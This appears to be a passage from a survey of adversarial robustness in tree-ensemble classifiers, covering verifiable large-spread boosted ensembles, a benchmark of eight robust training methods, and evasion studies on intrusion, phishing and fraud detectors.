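A boosted ensemble adds up its trees' scores instead of counting votes. The trees that take the smallest changes to attack are therefore not always the best targets, since those changes may barely move the total score when a larger one might overturn it. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) treats the attacker's choice as an optimization problem. Each leaf the attacker can reach requires a change of a certain size and moves the score towards the wrong class by a certain amount. The attacker picks at most one leaf per tree to move the score as far as possible without exceeding the limit on the total change.

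In a large-spread ensemble under L∞, attacking one tree doesn't use up the budget for attacking the others, so the attacker can force the worst reachable leaf in every tree at once. Adding up the scores of those leaves takes time proportional to the number of nodes and gives the exact worst-case score. For ordinary ensembles, the same sum is only a bound.

Under L0, L1 and L2, the attacker has one budget for all the trees, and the paper proves that checking remains NP-hard. This is to be expected for L1 and L2, because the earlier hardness proof by Wang and colleagues gave each stump its own feature, which automatically makes an ensemble large-spread. L0 needs a different proof because stumps are easy to check under that distance. The proof uses deeper trees whose outputs the attacker can shift only by changing several features together, so trees can differ in how many features must be changed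 as well as in how much the attacker gains.

The researchers treat these cases as knapsack problems and use the kind of dynamic programming that Wang and colleagues used for stumps, but go through the ensemble tree by tree instead of feature by feature. Suppose the correct class leads by 1.05 and an L0 attacker has these options:

| Tree | One feature changed | Two features changed |
|---|---|---|
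| A | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | – |
| C | – | 0.6 |

If the attacker can change two features, the largest gain is 0.8, from changing one in A and one in B, so the prediction holds. If the attacker can change three, changing one in A and two in C gains 1.1, which flips the prediction. An attacker who started with the changes that need the fewest features, those in A and B, could gain at most 1.0.

The running time grows with the size of the budget, which is small under L0. Under L1 and L2, the method first multiplies the costs by a power of ten to make them whole numbers, so costs with many decimal places make the table very large. Rounding in the attacker's favour keeps the table manageable, but the check may then fail to certify a robust input, as with stumps.

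Training is simpler than for forests. The researchers changed LightGBM so that once a tree uses a threshold, later trees cannot split the same feature at a threshold within 2ε of it. Unlike the shifting method, this lets LightGBM choose the best remaining split from the data and fit the leaf values to that split. Training may stop early if no useful splits remain.

The results below are for the strongest attacker tested in each case. Arrows again point from the ordinary ensemble's result to the large-spread ensemble's. The verifiers for ordinary ensembles had a time limit of ten seconds per input.

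| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 vs. 6 | L∞, 0.03 | 99% → 99% | 75–95% → 97% |
| Digits 2 vs. 6 | L0, 3 features | 99% → 99% | 23–65% → 96% |
| Digits 2 vs. 6 | L1, 0.15 | 99% → 99% | 80–88% → 84% |
| T-shirts vs. dresses | L∞, 0.015 | 97% → 97% | 47–89% → 88% |
| T-shirts vs. dresses | L0, 3 features | 97% → 96% | 86% → 85% |
| T-shirts vs. dresses | L1, 0.15 | 97% → 96% | 72% → 66% |
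| Web spam | L∞, 0.0008 | 99% → 99% | 61–97% → 96% |
| Web spam | L0, 3 features | 99% → 96% | unknown → 79% |
| Web spam | L1, 0.004 | 99% → 96% | unknown → 89% |

Under L∞, the restriction does not change clean accuracy, to the nearest percentage point. Under L0 and L1, the web-spam filter makes about four times as many errors with the restriction as without it. Robustness clearly improves only on the digits, most of all under L0. On clothing under L1, the large-spread ensemble is easier to evade than the unrestricted one. Calzavara and colleagues attribute such cases to the smaller size of some large-spread models. They suggest choosing a model's settings by its robustness as well as its accuracy, which is practical because robustness can be checked quickly.

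To compare checking times, they trained ordinary ensembles with as many trees and nodes as the large-spread ones and checked 500 inputs. For clothing at ε = 0.015, SILVA took 3,448 seconds and the new checker took 4. For web spam under L0, the exact program of Kantchelian and colleagues took 902 seconds and the new checker took 2. But SILVA was at least as fast as the new checker on the digits under L∞, so ordinary ensembles are not always slow to check.

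### Exact answers for small budgets

For web spam under L∞, the large-spread ensemble is as accurate as the ordinary one, and its adversarial accuracy is known to be 96%. The ordinary ensemble could be slightly more robust or much less robust, and finding out would take more than ten seconds per input. The large-spread restriction is clearly worth accepting for web spam. It is harder to justify for the malware forest, where it adds ten percentage points to the error rate.

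The budgets in these tests are also small. Robust training on the digits 2 and 6 often uses ε = 0.3, ten times the largest budget tested here. At that budget, different trees' thresholds on the same pixel would have to be more than 0.6 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so at most two trees could use that pixel. A user must also choose ε before training. The check is exact for budgets up to the chosen ε, but gives only a bound for larger ones.

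Robust training can also make checking easier, as it did for Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted trees. Their fast bound turned out to be tight on the datasets they tried, whereas the large-spread restriction guarantees before training that the check will be exact under L∞. Calzavara and colleagues suggest combining this restriction with robust training, but their experiments compare large-spread ensembles only with ordinary ones.

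## What independent comparisons find on tabular and security data

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods, with datasets, budgets and rival methods they chose themselves. A few studies evaluated robustness without introducing a training method. Gerlach and colleagues put eight existing methods through the same test in 2025. Three studies from 2026 trained no robust trees but measured the problem robust training is meant to fix, which is how easily attackers can evade ordinary models that detect network intrusions, phishing sites and payment fraud.

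### Eight methods in one test

Gerlach and colleagues chose each dataset's ε with a search that aims for a 10% relative loss of accuracy:

1. Train an ordinary random forest and guess a value of ε.
2. Use the exact mixed-integer linear program (MILP) to find out which test inputs an attacker can get misclassified within ε.
3. Compute the relative loss, and use its slope to estimate the ε at which it would reach 10%.
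4. Repeat until the loss is close enough to 10%.

The search stores the smallest successful change found for each input, so it rechecks only the inputs whose stored change is larger than the new ε. Using a tenth of the trees made the search 10 to more than 1,000 times faster. The trees have to keep nearly their full depth, because shallower trees can lead to a larger ε.

The researchers then tuned every method for both clean and adversarial accuracy. They also tuned the training ε, which could differ from the test ε. They limited the larger datasets to 10,000 points and repeated the training experiment seven times. The table gives median clean accuracy, then median adversarial accuracy, in percent. "Four-case" refers to the heuristic of Chen and colleagues, and "loss bound" to the boosting method of Andriushchenko and Hein.

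| Dataset | ε | Ordinary forest | Ordinary boosting | GROOT forest | Four-case forest | Four-case XGBoost | Loss bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.05 | 97 / 86 | 93 / 84 | 97 / 86 | 95 / 88 | 95 / 87 | 94 / 83 |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 92 / 83 | 85 / 80 | 94 / 92 | 94 / 88 | 91 / 80 | 92 / 90 |
| German credit | 0.06 | 73 / 70 | 69 / 66 | 70 / 69 | 74 / 71 | 73 / 70 | 73 / 72 |
| Census | 0.0033 | 85 / 84 | 81 / 81 | 85 / 84 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 |
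| Malware | 0.007 | 58 / 41 | 56 / 45 | 59 / 58 | 60 / 57 | 59 / 46 | 60 / 60 |
| Payment fraud | 0.00015 | 77 / 10 | 76 / 3 | 77 / 76 | 76 / 73 | 74 / 41 | 78 / 78 |

Robust training makes a large difference on the malware and fraud data, a moderate one on ionosphere, and almost none on wine, German credit and census. These differences are partly due to how the researchers chose ε. If an ordinary forest loses only a tenth of its accuracy under attack, a robust forest with the same clean accuracy can recover at most that tenth. On the last three datasets, tuning an ordinary forest for robustness worked about as well as robust training.

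The search should have set ε so that an ordinary forest loses 10%, but on the two datasets with large gains, the ordinary forests in the table lose 29% (malware) and 87% (payment fraud). These forests had different settings from those used in the search, but they were tuned for robustness, which should have reduced the loss. The size of the gain on these datasets therefore depends heavily on which ordinary forest is the baseline.

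Accuracy is also a weak measure for fraud detection, because a model can be very robust by rarely predicting fraud. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their boosted models did this, and they report neither detection rates nor false positives. On German credit, where 70% of applicants are good risks, no method's adversarial accuracy beats always predicting "good" by more than two points.

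A forest trained on randomly perturbed data had the highest clean accuracy on German credit, 78%, but only 50% under attack. Gerlach and colleagues conclude that the four-case version of XGBoost did not improve robustness, and say they are unsure why. However, their table shows an improvement on at least payment fraud, where it reaches 41% under attack, compared with 3% for ordinary boosting.

### Time to train and time to check

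GROOT forests and four-case forests trained in 0.15 to 4 seconds. The loss-bound method was about as robust or slightly more robust on most datasets, but took from 11 seconds to 47 minutes. TREANT took 9 to 48 minutes on the three small datasets and was never the most robust method on them. Gerlach and colleagues therefore consider GROOT and four-case forests the most efficient to train.

The methods rank differently by how long their finished models take to check. The exact program took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds to check a model on a test set, depending mostly on the dataset. On any one dataset, models from the slowest method took about 100 times as long to check as those from the fastest.

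- Ordinary boosted trees and four-case XGBoost were the fastest to check, but they were also among the least robust.
- Models trained with the loss bound took longer, as did TREANT forests, but often much less time than other forests.
- GROOT forests, four-case forests and ordinary forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees.
- Forests trained on noisy data were often slower still.

Checking took 10 to 100 times as long as training for GROOT and four-case forests, but only about a tenth as long as training for models trained with the loss bound. In most cases this lower ratio does not make up for the loss bound's slow training. On payment fraud, for example, 100 times GROOT's training time is about four minutes, while training one model with the loss bound took 47 minutes.

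Checking time matters more during tuning, because every candidate model has to be trained and then checked. Gerlach and colleagues kept this time manageable by checking candidates only on the validation set, a small part of the data. They had also tried a faster heuristic check, but its results were inconsistent.

It is not clear that boosting itself makes a model easier to check, because tuning gave each method its own tree depth and number of trees, and checking time rises steeply with both. Gerlach and colleagues doubt that size explains the whole difference in checking time, but they did not compare models of equal size. They also left out large-spread ensembles, whose structure guarantees a fast check under L∞.

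### Intrusion detectors that were hard to evade

Ordinary tree ensembles are not always fragile. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained a random forest and XGBoost on CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of normal and malicious network traffic. Each record, called a flow, summarises one connection. Zaro used a version in which other researchers had corrected many errors, and removed about 385,000 duplicate or contradictory flows, leaving 1.7 million. Both models flag a flow if its score exceeds that of 99% of harmless flows, so the false positive rate is about 1%.

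The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, including the sizes and timing of outgoing packets and the length of the connection. Under Zaro's rule, attackers control what their own computer sends and when, but not how the victim answers. The server's replies, the protocol and the packets' control flags stayed fixed.

Zaro measured ε in standard deviations of each feature's logarithm, so the attacker multiplies or divides a feature instead of adding a fixed amount to it. At ε = 0.2, the attacker can roughly double or halve a typical feature. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can change it by a factor of five, which Zaro regards as a stress test, not a realistic attack.

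The first attack queried the detector, raised or lowered one feature at a time by ε, and kept each change that lowered the score. At ε = 0.5, the forest still detected 99.8% of the altered attack flows and XGBoost 99.3%. This search can miss evasions because a full step of ε may jump over a narrow interval where the score is low. A second attack therefore tried values on both sides of the model's thresholds, but detection fell only to 99.3% for the forest and 99.2% for XGBoost.

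Zaro ran the exact program of Kantchelian and colleagues on up to 200 flows per attack type in each of five runs. Some flows remained undecided, so the result is a range.

| ε | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.8–99.9% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.8–99.3% | 99.3–99.7% |

Weak attacks therefore do not explain the high scores. The scores do depend on which features the attacker may change, and they cover only the sampled flows.

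On handwritten digits, by contrast, an attacker who could change every pixel was able to fool the ordinary boosted trees of Chen and colleagues with an average change of 0.064 to each pixel. Zaro suggests, but did not verify, that many splits in the intrusion detectors test features that the attacker cannot change.

An earlier study of the same corrected dataset supports the explanation. *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (Vitorino, Silva and colleagues, 2024) used only 24 features, all describing the timing and speed of the traffic, and let the attacker alter them within ranges learned from the data. Six of the 24 describe the server's side of the connection, which Zaro's tests did not let the attacker change. The share of attacks that an ordinary forest detected fell from 99.92% to 0.01%, and retraining on altered flows brought it back to 99.08%.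 *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* also allowed changes to every feature. On another intrusion dataset, the accuracy of its ordinary forest fell almost to zero when each feature could move by about 0.17 standard deviations.

These studies also used different attacks and budgets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the features. The alarm threshold may also matter. Zaro's models separate known attacks from harmless traffic almost perfectly, so a threshold that flags 1% of harmless flows is probably very low. The attacker then has to remove nearly all signs of an attack, whereas an attacker who alters a digit only has to make a wrong class score higher than the correct one.

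A detector that resists altered versions of known attacks can still miss new ones. When Zaro left one type of attack out of the training data and tested the models on it, the forest detected 76.2% of the unseen attacks on average and XGBoost only 40.2%, although the two were equally robust to altered flows. XGBoost caught only 10% of unseen port scans, in which an attacker probes a computer for open services. On a second dataset, recorded in 2018, both models again resisted altered attacks at ε = 0.2, and the forest detected 83.3% of unseen attacks on average, compared with 71.0% for XGBoost.

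### Phishing sites with cheap disguises

In phishing detection, attackers control some of the most informative features. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) used a public dataset of 11,055 websites with 30 features, each set to −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or 1 (legitimate). The attacker can only raise these values, which removes signs of phishing.

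The cost of a change depends on how long it takes. Moving a feature of the page itself up one step has a cost of 1, meaning an attacker can do it within a day. For example, getting a free security certificate can move the certificate feature from −1 to 1 at a cost of 2. The cost per step is 3 for features such as the length of the domain's registration, and 4 for the domain's age or its traffic, which take weeks or months to build up.

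To find the lowest-cost evasion for each site, the researchers tried combinations of changes in increasing order of total cost until the model classified the site as legitimate. This search is exact if the budget is sufficient. They applied it to 300 phishing sites that all four of their models had detected.

| Model | Accuracy | Median cost of evasion | Share of changes made to the three most-changed features |
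|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 2 | 96% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 2 | 84% |
| Boosted trees | 95.3% | 2 | 89% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 2 | 82% |

For the boosted trees, the three features were the certificate, the targets of the page's links, and the address its forms send data to. An attacker with a budget of 4 could disguise 97% or 98% of the sites. Limiting the attacker to 50 queries raised the share of sites still detected at a budget of 2 by no more than eight percentage points.

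Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness in phishing detection is "governed by feature economics rather than model complexity". They support this with a proposition about a cost floor. Let c be the lowest cost of any single change. If a share α of the detected sites can evade the model with one change of cost c, then at least a share α of those sites have an evasion cost of at most c, regardless of the type of model.

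The proposition is true, but it implies less about robust training than the conclusion suggests. The share α depends on the model, and it would be zero for a model that ignored every feature that is easy to change, though such a model would probably be less accurate. All four models in the study came from ordinary training, which does not reward the use of features that are hard to change. The study therefore shows that switching from one ordinary model to another does not help, but it does not show whether robust training would.

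Robust training could help detect a phishing site whose domain is a week old and has no visitors. The attacker can fix the certificate and the links in a day, but a model trained against easy changes like these could learn to rely on the domain's age and traffic instead. TREANT's forests similarly shifted away from the attacked features, and the cost-based ranges of Yizheng Chen and colleagues would let an analyst describe such an attacker directly.

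Robust training cannot help detect a phishing page on a hijacked website that is old and popular. The features that are hard for an attacker to change already look legitimate, and after a few easy changes the page may match a legitimate one on all 30 features. No model can then tell the two apart, however it is trained, so the defender needs new features. Monotone constraints do not solve the problem either. They stop attackers from evading detection by adding content, but here the attacker removes evidence of phishing, which is supposed to lower a monotone model's score.

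Allagan and colleagues reduced the data to eight features, most of them hard to change, but kept the certificate, which is easy to change. Accuracy fell to about 90% for the tree ensembles, and the median cost of evasion was still 2. Nearly every evasion started with a change to the certificate. When they also prevented attackers from setting the hardest-to-change features to fully legitimate values, 17% to 19% of the sites could no longer evade the tree ensembles, mainly because their certificates were already valid and could not be improved. All the sites could still evade the logistic regression. The study did not test a detector without any easily changed features, so it does not show how much accuracy a detector would lose without them.

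### Attacks that do nothing to XGBoost

A tree ensemble can also score high on robustness because the attack used to test it does not work on trees. Many standard attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's loss fastest. A tree ensemble's output is constant between thresholds and jumps at them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives these attacks no direction to follow.

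*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural network, XGBoost and a combined model on four financial datasets. It labels the results of its gradient attack on XGBoost "no-op" because the attack does not change the inputs. A reader who missed the label could mistake XGBoost's unchanged performance for robustness.

The results were very different for attacks that don't use gradients. The benchmark's main measure is PR-AUC, which summarises how well a model ranks rare frauds above ordinary transactions. Random guessing scores about the share of frauds in the data, which is 0.035 for the online-payment dataset. On that dataset, Square Attack reduced XGBoost's score to 0.037 and HopSkipJump to 0.060.

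Estimating the gradient does not solve the problem. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* used ZOO, which estimates the gradient by changing one feature slightly and measuring the effect on the loss. If the change crosses no threshold, the loss stays the same and the estimate is zero. On phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy averaged over the budgets was 0.980 under ZOO and 0.362 under Square Attack, compared with 0.981 on clean data. Giving ZOO eight times as many queries did not lower XGBoost's accuracy. On all four security datasets, the average accuracy gap between the two attacks was more than 0.5.

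Square Attack can also be misleading. On a credit-card fraud dataset, XGBoost kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack, but HopSkipJump reduced it to 0.002, about the level of random guessing. HopSkipJump may have made larger changes, because it looks for the nearest evading input instead of searching within a fixed budget, but the Square Attack result alone would still be poor evidence that the model is robust.

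Zeng and colleagues also show that discarding impossible records after an attack can hide a weakness. In their loan dataset, the monthly instalment has to match the amount, the interest rate and the term. When an attack on the neural network ignored this rule, it produced mostly impossible loans and an average of only 3.7 valid evasions. An attack that recalculated the instalment after every step and changed only fields that a borrower can influence produced an average of 2,832.3 valid evasions with the same ε.

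Filtering also moved XGBoost from the least robust of the three models to the most robust under Square Attack on the online-payment data. But the filtered scores may be a poor measure of robustness. The gradient attack on the neural network produced no valid records, and the filtered score was identical to the score without an attack. The benchmark therefore seems to replace discarded records with the originals, which would mean that the filtered scores mostly measure performance on unaltered records.

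On the online-payment data, restricting which fields the attacker could change reduced evasions more than requiring valid records did. An attack that produced valid categories found 93.7 evasions of the neural network on average, but 4.3 when it could change only the fields that a fraudster controls. This agrees with Zaro's results for network traffic. FraudBench did not run these constrained attacks on XGBoost, and it tested adversarial training only on the neural network.

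### Why published figures are hard to compare

How large a change a given ε allows depends on how the features are scaled. Most papers on robust trees rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1, while security studies often use standard deviations. Suppose connections last up to 120 seconds but most take less than one. On a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.05 allows a change of six seconds, enough to turn almost any short connection into any other. On Zaro's logarithmic scale, the same ε allows a change of about 18% in a typical feature. A single extreme value in the data can also widen a feature's range, so that the same ε on the 0-to-1 scale lets the attacker make larger changes.

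Each study also reports a different measure.

| Study | Budget | Main measure of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.05–0.3 of each feature's range, in training | Mean distortion needed to fool the model |
| *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* | Up to 0.3 standard deviations | Accuracy averaged over all budgets |
| Zaro | 0.05–0.5 standard deviations of the logarithm | Share of attacks detected at 1% false positives |
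| Allagan and colleagues | Total cost of up to 18 | Median cost of evasion |
| Zeng and colleagues | 0.1 standard deviations | PR-AUC under attack |

Converting any of these figures into another requires the results for the individual inputs. Two models with the same mean distortion, for instance, can have very different adversarial accuracies.

Small test samples add noise. Exact checks are slow, so Chen and colleagues used 100 inputs for several of their models, and *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* used 300, or 120 for HopSkipJump. If a model classifies 90 of 100 attacked inputs correctly, its true adversarial accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 95%. In the comparison by Gerlach and colleagues, the wine test set has only about 36 bottles, so a single bottle changes the measured accuracy by almost three percentage points, which is more than many of the differences between robust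 methods.

Errors in the data can matter more than the choice of method. Vitorino and colleagues ran the same experiment on the original and corrected versions of CIC-IDS2017. A random forest retrained on altered flows detected 74% of the attacks under evasion on the original data and 99% on the corrected version. Duplicates also cause problems, because a random split can put near-identical records in both the training and test sets. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, detection under attack at ε = 0.2 fell from 99.8% to 98.5% for the forest and to 98.2% for XGBoost.

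Nearly all these attacks change the numbers that describe a file, a website or a connection, not the thing itself. Some of the altered numbers are impossible, because the two values of a yes-or-no feature are always at least two standard deviations apart, and a change of 0.3 standard deviations produces a value that no real website can have. Such a change can still cross a threshold and count as an evasion.

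In Zaro's tests, between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke some arithmetic rule, such as the rule that bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. These errors barely changed detection. When Zaro repeated the query attack at ε = 0.5 and recalculated the dependent features after every step, the forest detected 99.7% of the flows instead of 99.8%, and XGBoost detected 99.4% instead of 99.3%. An altered flow that satisfies these rules may still be one that no sequence of packets could produce. To test that, researchers would have to alter the traffic itself and recompute the features, which none of these studies did.
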